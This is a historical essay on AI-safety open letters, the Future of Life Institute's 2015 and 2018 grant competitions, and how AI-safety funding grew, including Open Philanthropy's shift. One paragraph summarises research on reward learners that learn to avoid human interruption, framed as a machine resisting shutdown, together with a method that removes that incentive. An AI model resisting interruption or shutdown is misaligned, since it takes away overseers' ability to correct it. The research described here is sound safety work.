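| Current and former heads of professional bodies | Tom Dietterich (president of AAAI), Francesca Rossi (president of the International Joint Conference on AI), Eric Horvitz, Tom Mitchell |
| Deep learning researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun (Facebook), Ilya Sutskever (Google) |
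| Other academics in AI | Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Leslie Pack Kaelbling, Michael Wooldridge, Toby Walsh |
| Company and laboratory leaders | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind), Peter Norvig (Google), Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI), Jen-Hsun Huang (NVIDIA) |
| Existing safety organisations | Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (FHI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser (MIRI), Huw Price and Martin Rees (CSER) |
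| Famous people from outside AI | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak |

The last two groups overlap more than they seem to, since Musk, like Hawking, was an adviser to CSER.

The number of signatures grew quickly once anyone could sign. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) reports more than 4,000 by 18 January, and the total eventually passed 8,000. Future of Life Institute's *AI open letter signatories* (2016) describes email checks, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. These checks help show that a signature is genuine, but not that the signatory is an expert, so the total matters much less than the names in the table.

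Even those signatures are weak evidence of fear of superintelligence. Selman, who contributed to both texts, told Popular Science that they were meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", and that it would be useful for a few people to try to define the question. This is hard to reconcile with FLI's own FAQ, which describes starting research on superintelligent systems as a large part of the purpose of the institute's research programme. Itamar Arel, who ran a deep learning company, signed because he expected machines to take blue-collar jobs faster than society could adjust. Horvitz also signed, and before the end of the month he was publicly playing down the danger that worried Gates.

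The signatures show that these people thought research on the effects and reliability of AI was worth doing, and that they did not mind appearing on a list with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Their willingness to appear on that list was probably more important for AI safety, which had suffered for years because academics feared that association. A young researcher could now cite the support of AAAI's president, rather than Musk's, when describing this kind of work to a head of department.

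Journalists and donors meanwhile read the letter as a warning. CNET's story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" and gave readers little idea of how bland the letter was. Tegmark complained that within a day the media had called it "apocalyptic". Popular Science's reporter attacked this coverage at length, but had to add a correction after Musk gave FLI $10 million for research and talked about civilisation failing to recover. The reporter admitted to having underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Musk explained the gift by pointing to the researchers: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The letter does not contain the phrase "AI safety", but Musk was now citing experts instead of asking people to trust his own judgement.

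### Asking for a ban, and agreeing on principles

The January list included autonomous weapons. In it, Russell and colleagues asked whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for a ban, and whether a ban could be enforced. Six months later, FLI called for a ban in a new letter. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) reported the letter on 27 July, and Russell and Walsh presented it at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories wanted to ban offensive weapons that operate "beyond meaningful human control". FLI argued in its FAQ that such weapons would suit assassins and ethnic killers, and that once one major power developed them, an arms race would make them as common as Kalashnikov rifles.

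By the end of the year more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and 17,000 other people had signed, according to Conn. That was more than twice as many names as the January letter had drawn, even though the new demand was much stronger. Hassabis, LeCun, Horvitz, Norvig and Etzioni signed both. A ban would have had little effect on most signers, since few of them were likely to build such weapons, and the words "offensive" and "meaningful" left room for defensive systems and for weapons under human supervision. The danger was also easy to picture without any theory of superintelligence.

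The effects of the autonomous weapons letter are harder to find. Conn's review lists interviews and a place at the top of the New Yorker's list of technology quotes for 2015, but no government commitment. FLI added AI researchers' names to a campaign for a ban that had begun before the letter. Heather Roff, who spoke in Puerto Rico about autonomous weapons, belonged to a group that had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics had promised in 2014 not to build such weapons.

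The letter also drew opposition from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which argued that trying to stop an arms race would harm AI research and national security, and described people worried about AI as Luddites. The Future of Life Institute replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that the goal of its movement was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure the research could continue.

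FLI next tried a set of principles. In January 2017 it took a group of AI researchers to Asilomar, the site of the 1975 and 2009 meetings. The meeting was again private. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (The New York Times, 2018) reports that LeCun attended. The participants produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the group, and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed them. The principles cover topics including research funding, transparency, arms races and self-improving machines. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

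A 90% rule lets a small minority block a principle, which favours wording that nobody could strongly object to. One of the principles holds that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". A company could spend almost any amount on safety and claim to have met that standard. FLI came to see the problem. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, its open letter of March 2023, quotes this principle, says that "this level of planning and management is not happening", and calls the competition between laboratories "out-of-control".

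### Research, priority or a halt

The letters since 2023 have asked for more than the letter of January 2015, in different ways.

| Letter | Request | Signatories | Traceable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest | More than 30,000, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak | No leading company paused in response |
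| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The president of the European Commission quoted it in a speech that September |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Tens of thousands, including Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak and well-known people from both left and right | FLI used nearly the same demand in a later declaration |

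The pause letter reversed FLI's earlier reply to the think tank, because its aim was to slow AI development down. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the demand did not cover all AI research and did not apply to systems already on the market. A note at the top warns that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so even with a precise demand, FLI could not be sure why people had signed. But a signature now showed that someone was willing to stop a particular activity, which a signature on the 2015 letter had not shown.

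The heads of the leading companies did not sign the pause letter, but two months later they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The organisers wanted to show how many experts shared the worry. Unlike the researchers' 2015 letter, which proposed something to do but avoided naming the danger, the 2023 statement named the danger and left the response open. This makes it far better evidence of what its signatories believed, but signing it did not commit company heads to stop training larger models.

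A request to halt work burdens particular people and succeeds only if competitors stop too, whereas a request for research can succeed with one willing donor, which is roughly what happened in January 2015. The weapons letter shows that researchers will also sign a ban when it mainly restricts other people's work. Between 2015 and 2023 the wording of the letters changed, but AI also became much more capable and some people became more worried, so comparing the letters cannot isolate how a demand affects support.

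The 2025 statement asks for the longest halt, with no end date. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats its conditions and would lift a prohibition only after there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Scientists who disagreed widely in 2015 might take a very long time to reach such a consensus, and many supporters presumably want that delay.

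In July 2026, employees of the AI companies returned to something closer to the original approach. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It explains that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, people whose own work a slowdown would affect.

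The meaning of a signature was again ambiguous. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The headline *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) stayed close to the letter's request, but *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) was closer to Gao's statement.

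## How the first AI safety grants were awarded

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI published its open letter, CSER (2015) announced that Elon Musk had provided $10 million for research grants on safe and beneficial AI. Most of it would go to technical research, and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The donation was probably several times the whole field's yearly spending, and FLI, which had to distribute it, relied almost entirely on volunteers.

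### The call for proposals

FLI called for proposals the same month and set the first deadline for 1 March. It offered about $6 million in this round and planned to spend the other $4 million later on the areas that looked most promising. Small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a research centre on AI policy could get up to about $2 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* contains the text of the call.

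FLI would pay only for making AI "more robust and/or beneficial", not for making it more capable. It gave priority to research that would still help if AI became far more capable. Work on near-term problems also qualified if it was likely to be an important first step, so researchers could take part without caring about superintelligence, as they could with the open letter. FLI also wanted projects that ordinary funders would turn down, and warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science, or for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

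Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words with a rough budget and a CV. The Future of Life Institute's panel chose some of them to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel of scientists then ranked them. Nearly 300 teams applied, a large number for such a small field, and the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts their requests at $105 million, more than 17 times the sum on offer. The number of applications shows that many researchers could connect their work to AI safety, but not that they were worried about it, since a first application took only a few hundred words and academics are always looking for grants.

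### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy, which was making AI one of its priorities that spring, followed the competition from the start. Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later chief executive of Anthropic. They thought FLI would have to reject promising work if it had only $6 million, and in May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), it set the final sum at $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest.

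Open Philanthropy paid partly for the extra projects themselves and partly for field-building, meaning spending intended to create a research community more than to produce any single result. This was the first competition to offer mainstream academics money for AI safety, and Open Philanthropy feared that good applicants who were turned away might lose interest in the subject permanently.

The other reason was that FLI could spend at most $6 million of Musk's money on this round, and had to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount in each year of their project, so FLI could use all the money if it chose only three-year projects. Any shorter project would take up part of the first year's $2 million and leave some of the later money unspent, as in this invented example.

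| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year projects | $1.4M | $1.4M | $1.4M | $4.2M |
| Two-year projects | $0.4M | $0.4M | | $0.8M |
| One-year projects | $0.2M | | | $0.2M |
| Total spent | $2.0M | $1.8M | $1.4M | $5.2M |
| Left over | $0 | $0.2M | $0.6M | $0.8M |

FLI could not use the left-over $800,000 for another project from the same round, because any new project would also need first-year money, all of which is already committed. If a second donor with no such restriction pays the $1 million for the shorter projects, all of Musk's money can go to three-year projects. The total then rises from $5.2 million to $7 million, so the second donor's $1 million adds $1.8 million of research.

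The real gain was probably smaller, because a cheaper remedy was also available. Lempel helped rework the budgets of about ten projects, sometimes by spreading one or two years of funding over three. Some researchers then found it harder to plan and hire, because FLI issued each multi-year grant as a series of one-year grants.

### How much FLI gave, and to whom

FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. The press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), gave the planned total as "about $7 million". In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) described the teams as "recommended for funding" because a community foundation held the money in a fund that FLI could only advise.

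The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since published other totals. The $11 million in its *$11M AI safety research program launched* evidently combines Open Philanthropy's grant with Musk's full pledge. FLI's annual report for 2015 gives $7.1 million, close to the $7,186,000 available from the two donors, but the 37 grants listed in the report add up to $6,704,830. FLI's later page on the programme gives $6.5 million, with no explanation for the difference.

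The most likely explanation is that the teams actually received $6.5 million. FLI paid the grants in yearly instalments, and the later ones depended on progress. FLI's 2015 accounts, *2016 Annual Report* (2017) and *2017 Annual Report* (2018) show how much it spent each year and what share went to AI research. Together they imply that it had paid roughly $6 million by the end of 2017, and some first-round payments continued into 2018. A few projects that ended early or took less money than planned would account for the difference.

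FLI had published a rough plan for dividing the money between subjects. Some projects fit more than one subject, but by an approximate sorting of the 37 grants, computer science got more than its planned share and education got less.

| Subject | Planned share | Grants | Amount | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 25 | $4.0M | 60% |
| Policy, law, ethics and economics | 35% | 8 | $2.2M | 33% |
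| Education, workshops and conferences | 15% | 4 | $0.4M | 7% |

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy centre that FHI would run with CSER. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), this would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human machines. MIRI received $250,000 to study how to keep a superintelligent system's goals in line with human interests, and another $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project it housed. AI Impacts said its grant paid for one part-time researcher for a year, with a little left for workshops and the website.

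Most of the winners worked in universities, and many of their projects did not depend on Bostrom's ideas. Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, got $200,000 to study how a system can detect situations its designers did not anticipate, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI, wanted robots to explain their decisions. Michael Webb, at Stanford, studied how an economy should adjust to AI, and Heather Roff worked on what "meaningful human control" of a weapon should mean.

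### What went wrong

FLI limited overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, to 15%. Research universities usually charge much more, and some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate an exception with their institutions.

FLI's advice on budgets did more damage. After the first round, some expert reviewers wanted to spread the money more widely, and FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. In its call for proposals, FLI had given that figure as roughly the minimum. Finalists had to decide whether to write a 15-page proposal for a smaller grant than they had expected. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing for this reason, but they stayed. Other strong applicants from leading institutions did withdraw, and Open Philanthropy never got to ask them why. Twelve of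 the 37 grants were for less than $100,000.

Open Philanthropy suspected that the withdrawals were partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. That project received $121,642 to work on predicting when such a network will be wrong. The first safety programme therefore funded relatively little work on the systems that were improving fastest.

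Relations between FLI and its second donor, Open Philanthropy, were also awkward, because Open Philanthropy wanted a frank account of the proposals' weaknesses from an organisation that was asking it for money. FLI shared all the proposals and the panel's written reports, but Open Philanthropy came to think that FLI's early estimate of the number of high-quality proposals had been too optimistic. Open Philanthropy blamed itself for a separate misunderstanding over the press release.

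Open Philanthropy also disclosed the social ties involved at some length. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Five applicants had links to FHI, where Beckstead was a research associate, and two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a trustee. MIRI's director shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely tied to Open Philanthropy. Musk was an adviser to CSER, which shared the largest grant. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the research priorities behind the call for proposals, received the largest grant for a single research project, $342,727.

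These ties do not show favouritism. In such a small field, it would have been hard to find well-informed judges who knew none of the applicants, and excluding Russell would have been odd. Open Philanthropy also thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without undue preference for either mainstream academics or the existing safety groups. The ties matter more for assessing the programme's results, because Dewey, who had helped to run it, later joined Open Philanthropy and supplied many of the judgements in its review of the programme.

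### What the researchers produced

By the end of 2016, FLI was reporting that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops. Both figures overstate what the grants produced. The list of papers includes a MIRI working paper and a technical report dated 2013, two years before the competition, and the grants had paid for 15 workshops and five courses. FLI reported another 33 papers for 2017.

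Some of the papers made the old arguments about superintelligence precise enough to work on. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind studied a machine that learns from rewards and sometimes has to be stopped by people. Each interruption reduces its reward, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it. This problem is a small mathematical version of Bostrom's worry that a machine would resist being switched off. Their method removes the incentive by making the learner ignore the interruptions in its training data.

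Owain Evans and his colleagues worked on inferring people's preferences from their behavior. A program that assumes people always act in their own best interests will conclude that someone who puts off a job all evening does not want it done. Evans's team built models that allow for procrastination, ignorance and other human failings, so that a program can infer people's goals despite their mistakes.

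Other papers are harder to distinguish from ordinary computer science. One, from Russell's grant, improves a standard planning method by grouping similar situations. FLI wrote in its summary that this gives artificial agents "further foresight". That might be useful for safety, but it also sounds like making AI more capable, which the call had ruled out.

In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy also said it had become more concerned that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research and carry on as before. It was surprised by how cheap many projects were. A number of three-year grants averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. Its rough verdicts on the grants were mixed.

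| Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 | Grants |
|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the competition | 9 |
| Policy and strategy projects, some of which might have happened anyway | 6 |
| People and groups in effective altruism, somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway | 8 |
| Rationality training programmes, likely to be valuable | 2 |

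If these groups do not overlap, the review gave no opinion on eight grants. So about a third of the grants looked both good and dependent on the competition. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. But Dewey had good reason to be kind to the programme, which makes the lukewarm verdict easier to believe.

The review also estimated what Open Philanthropy's involvement had changed. When it decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects would otherwise have gone unfunded, and after a year six of those were going fairly well. Amodei, who had joined the review panel, argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to be rejected in the first round. Ten went through and four won grants. The review counts those four in his favour, but this is weak evidence because he sat on the panel he had to persuade. Lempel thought the benefits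 justified the money, but was less sure that they justified his time.

### The second round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a second competition in December 2017. It said AI safety by then had many more research groups and possible funders, but most of them worked on problems with current systems. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) therefore limited the new round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. Applicants had to explain how their work related to AGI, although in 2015 FLI had welcomed researchers with no interest in it.

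FLI had learned from some of the complaints. It lowered the expected minimum grant to $50,000, told applicants that proposals could be short, and warned that it would not fund anyone who repackaged an existing research programme. It kept the 15% limit on overhead.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million. FLI funded ten of them, about one in 18, compared with about one in eight in 2015. The ten grants totalled $2 million, which came from Musk's original pledge (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). The two rounds therefore account for at most about $8 million of his $10 million. Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford won grants again, and Allan Dafoe of Yale received $276,000 for a programme on the governance of AI. Open Philanthropy separately gave FLI $100,000, mostly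 to organise a call for technical research on risks from advanced AI.

### Research, legitimacy or recruits?

The programme funded some research, but probably not enough to justify the attention it received. Its $6.7 million was a small sum to divide among 37 teams over three years, and some of the work would have happened without it.

The case that the grants helped make AI safety a legitimate field is stronger. In February 2016 Dietterich gave his presidential address to AAAI on "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence", a topic close to that of his grant. Four months later, grant holders from Stanford and Oregon State ran a workshop with MIRI researchers at one of the main machine learning conferences, and an organiser wrote that "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions". In 2009, by contrast, an AAAI panel had mostly wanted to reassure the public. Tegmark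 has credited the Puerto Rico conference and the grants with making AI safety mainstream.

He is hardly neutral, and the effects of the grants are difficult to separate from those of the letter. Dietterich had signed the letter before he received any of Musk's money. An NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell then persuaded the agency to put similar language into one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any part in that decision. It also wondered if they had encouraged DARPA's programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. The grants probably helped to keep the subject respectable after the letter by giving some senior researchers a reason to spend time on it.

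The number of people the programme recruited is the least clear of its results. Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course at Berkeley on "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016, and MIRI and FHI held a 22-day series of talks and workshops that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. Two of the 2015 winners returned for funding in 2018, but this is weak evidence because only ten grants were available. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, had taken a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind by the end of 2016, but she was already committed to the subject. Open Philanthropy thought that taking part might have deepened Amodei's interest, but it was not confident of this, and he was already advising it on AI.

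An obvious way to test the grants' effect would be to compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out and see who was still working on AI safety five years later. The competition was unusually well suited to this because it had nearly 300 applicants and a ranked list. But outsiders cannot easily make the comparison, because FLI and Open Philanthropy kept the rejected proposals confidential.

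## How much AI safety spending grew, and how much of that the warnings caused

Annual spending on AI safety nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, from about $1.75 million to $6.56 million. Roughly half of the increase was grant money from FLI's competition, most of it from Musk, and is clearly connected to the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter. The other half is much harder to trace to any warning. After 2016, Open Philanthropy became the field's main donor, and its leader has explained in unusual detail what changed his mind.

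### Counting the money

Seb Farquhar made these estimates for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), in research that FLI paid for, and published them in February 2017. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is a copy of his post. He counted only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. "Strategy" in the table means work on how advanced AI might develop and how governments and others should respond. All figures are in millions of dollars.

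| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research in companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research in non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.1 |

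Farquhar's charts show $10.5 million for 2017. About $1 million of the difference between the charts and his table is a guess at the budget of the Center for Applied Rationality, which he left out of the table. He also writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, although the table shows growth of about 60%. He called the forecast "a very loose guess", and the figures for earlier years are also fairly rough.

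He tried to count money when people spent it, not when a donor announced it. FLI chose its winners in 2015, but universities take months to process a grant, so he assumed that the winners spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If he had counted the grants when FLI awarded them, the total would have jumped to nearly $10 million in 2015 and then fallen to about $4 million in 2016. The steady doubling in the table therefore comes partly from how he spread the grants over time.

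For companies, Farquhar asked researchers roughly how much time they and others spent on safety, and valued each full-time researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. This was far more than many non-profits paid, so the total could rise when somebody changed jobs. Suppose a non-profit employs five researchers at $60,000 each, and one leaves to do the same work at DeepMind. Estimated spending rises from $300,000 to $540,000 ($240,000 at the non-profit and $300,000 at DeepMind), an increase of 80%, although the same five people are doing the same work. If the non-profit then hires a replacement, estimated spending reaches $600,000, double the original figure, while the number of researchers has grown by a fifth.

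Several important researchers left MIRI, FLI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI in this period. Farquhar noted this problem himself, though he added that a researcher might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind. His estimate of company spending in 2016 would pay for only about five people for a full year, and it may still be too high. DeepMind had three or four safety researchers by the end of 2016, but most had only just arrived.

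Farquhar also left out mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification, unless the researchers said they were working on AI safety, because its cost was hard to estimate and he could not easily tell how much of it was relevant. A professor who had studied verification for years would therefore add nothing to the 2014 total and be counted only after winning an FLI grant. Some of the growth is thus a change in what people called their work, which also worried Open Philanthropy when it reviewed the grants.

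Subject to these cautions, three sources account for almost all of the $4.8 million increase between 2014 and 2016. Applying Farquhar's 37% to the roughly $6.5 million that FLI's winners received gives $2.4 million, or half of the increase. Company researchers account for $1.6 million, and growth in MIRI's budget for $0.8 million. In 2015, before the winners had spent much of their money, MIRI and the companies were responsible for nearly all of the growth.

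### How Open Philanthropy changed its mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, he recalls being struck most by the fact that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He thought experts would be worried if the danger were real, so they probably had good reasons not to be. His best guess at their reason was that advanced AI could be a "tool", which analyses information and leaves the decisions to people, rather than an "agent", which acts in pursuit of its own goals. He relied on both points in a long critique of MIRI that he published in 2012.

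Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have an argument against it. In January 2014, about three months before the article by Hawking and his co-authors, he and his staff began a formal inquiry. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) cites interviews with Tom Mitchell and Stuart Russell from February 2014. In June, before Bostrom's book went on sale, Karnofsky wrote that his "current guess" was that researchers were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on, and that if so he hoped to make it a priority.

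Karnofsky's "most dramatic update" came from the reception of *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, including from public figures, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers he read used his tool argument. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He concluded that the experts had never had a strong counterargument, because most of them had not considered the question.

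Open Philanthropy paused its inquiry when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, and sent two people. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* of early 2015 describes the conference as "a major update" and the cause as "highly important and worthy of investment". Open Philanthropy still ranked preparing for pandemics and biological weapons first, and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and solar storms. It hesitated partly because it looks for causes that other donors neglect, and after Musk's gift of $10 million it could not tell whether AI safety was still one of them. The large number of strong applications to FLI's competition helped to resolve that doubt.

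Open Philanthropy's reading of the open letter also changed. In early 2015 it thought the letter made it "fairly clear" that many experts saw real risks worth preparing for. By August, GiveWell was uncertain whether the signatories had meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, but it saw reason for concern either way. If they had, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously, and if they had signed without thinking hard about it, that was worrying because nobody else was better placed to examine the question. This argument has some merit, but it reaches the same conclusion whatever the signatories believed, so it does not give their signatures much weight as evidence.

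By September the field was growing so quickly that Open Philanthropy thought it might need a full-time specialist, according to GiveWell's second *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015). It began a trial with Daniel Dewey, who had helped run FLI's competition. It also regretted spending so much time on the FLI grant, which had slowed its search for a biosecurity specialist.

On 29 April 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI risk would be "a major priority" for the year. Dewey would work on it full time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would each spend a lot of their time on it. A week later, Karnofsky set out the reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.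 He thought there was already useful technical work to do, and that far too little of it was being done "despite recent media attention".

In this post, Karnofsky treated publicity mainly as a hazard. He believed that efforts to raise the profile of the risks had contributed to inaccurate coverage, which could bring premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole subject. His staff had asked to speak to 35 researchers and had spoken to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent people who were probably sceptical had declined to talk. In September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) described himself in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* as a former sceptic who had become "an advocate".

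The money followed, as Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* and Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* record.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's grants for AI risk | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | FLI's competition |
| 2016 | About $11 million | A new centre at Berkeley ($5.56 million), the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms ($2.4 million), FHI (about $2 million), MIRI ($500,000) |
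| 2017 | About $40 million | OpenAI ($30 million); MIRI and research groups at Berkeley and Stanford ($6.5 million together) |

These sums are awards, often spread over several years, so they do not fit directly into Farquhar's table. The grant to OpenAI was $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy 2017), and one year of it was about as large as the forecast Farquhar had made a month earlier for the entire field. The grant was also for general support, and OpenAI did a great deal besides safety. MIRI's share of the 2017 money was $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* explains that the 2016 grant had been small because of "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

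### Which donors responded to the warnings?

A donor who gave money after a warning did not necessarily give it because of the warning. In the grades below, a link is "strong" if the donor decided after the event and named it as a main reason. It is "partial" if the event was one influence among several. It is "unsupported" if the donor had decided earlier, or if only the timing suggests a connection. Bostrom's book and FLI's conference and letter get separate grades from the famous warnings and the press coverage, because donors may have responded to one but not the other.

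| Money | When the donor decided | Link to the book, conference or letter | Link to famous warnings and press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's $10 million | January 2015 | Strong | Unsupported |
| Open Philanthropy's grants | Inquiry from January 2014, priority in 2016 | Strong | Partial |
| Safety research at DeepMind and Google Brain | 2015–16, after earlier interest at DeepMind | Unsupported | Unsupported |
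| Growth in MIRI's other income | Mostly 2014–15 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Jaan Tallinn's support | Before 2014 | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Musk announced his gift within days of the conference and the letter, and cited the researchers' endorsement as his reason. Open Philanthropy also credits the conference with allowing FLI to raise private money. But *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (Oxford Martin School, 2015) quotes him as saying "I agree with them", which suggests that he already held the view and was glad that others shared it. He had already recommended Bostrom's book and was an adviser to CSER. Without the conference, he might well have given money to somebody else, though perhaps less, and probably not through an open competition for university researchers.

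Musk's warnings and his gift came from the same belief, so it would be odd to say that the warnings caused the gift. There is no sign that Hawking's interview or the newspaper stories influenced him.

Open Philanthropy's link to the book and the conference is well documented. Karnofsky wrote his long account in 2016, and hindsight may have altered his memories, but the posts from early 2015 give much the same order of events. The role of famous people is less certain. He lists the approval of "public figures" among the things that surprised him about the book's reception, but the only one he names there is Russell, an AI researcher. He doesn't mention Hawking or Gates in his explanation.

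A strong link between the warnings and Open Philanthropy's funding doesn't show what it would have done without them. Karnofsky was already leaning towards AI in June 2014, so the book and conference may only have brought his decision forward by a year or two. Among his other reasons, he says that deep learning weakened his tool argument. Its systems were hard to inspect, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by pursuing rewards, looked like a quicker way to build an agent than a tool. He had also come to put more trust in the effective altruism movement, which had taken AI risk seriously for years. During 2015 he came to think transformative AI might arrive sooner than he had expected.

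Open Philanthropy's grantmaking was also growing overall, from less than $20 million recommended in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2016. If AI had kept its 2015 share, it would have received about $6 million in 2016 instead of $11 million, so overall growth could account for roughly half of the rise in AI funding. The AI warnings do not explain the grants to other areas that year, which included about $21 million for biosecurity, $20 million for criminal justice reform and $15 million for farm animal welfare.

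The companies are the weakest case. DeepMind's founders had been in touch with Tallinn since 2011, and deep learning was giving companies both more money and more reason to study how their systems could fail. DeepMind and Google researchers did sign the letter, so it may have made safety research easier to propose inside a company, but the timing is the only evidence for this. (OpenAI, which Musk helped to found, is a different matter.)

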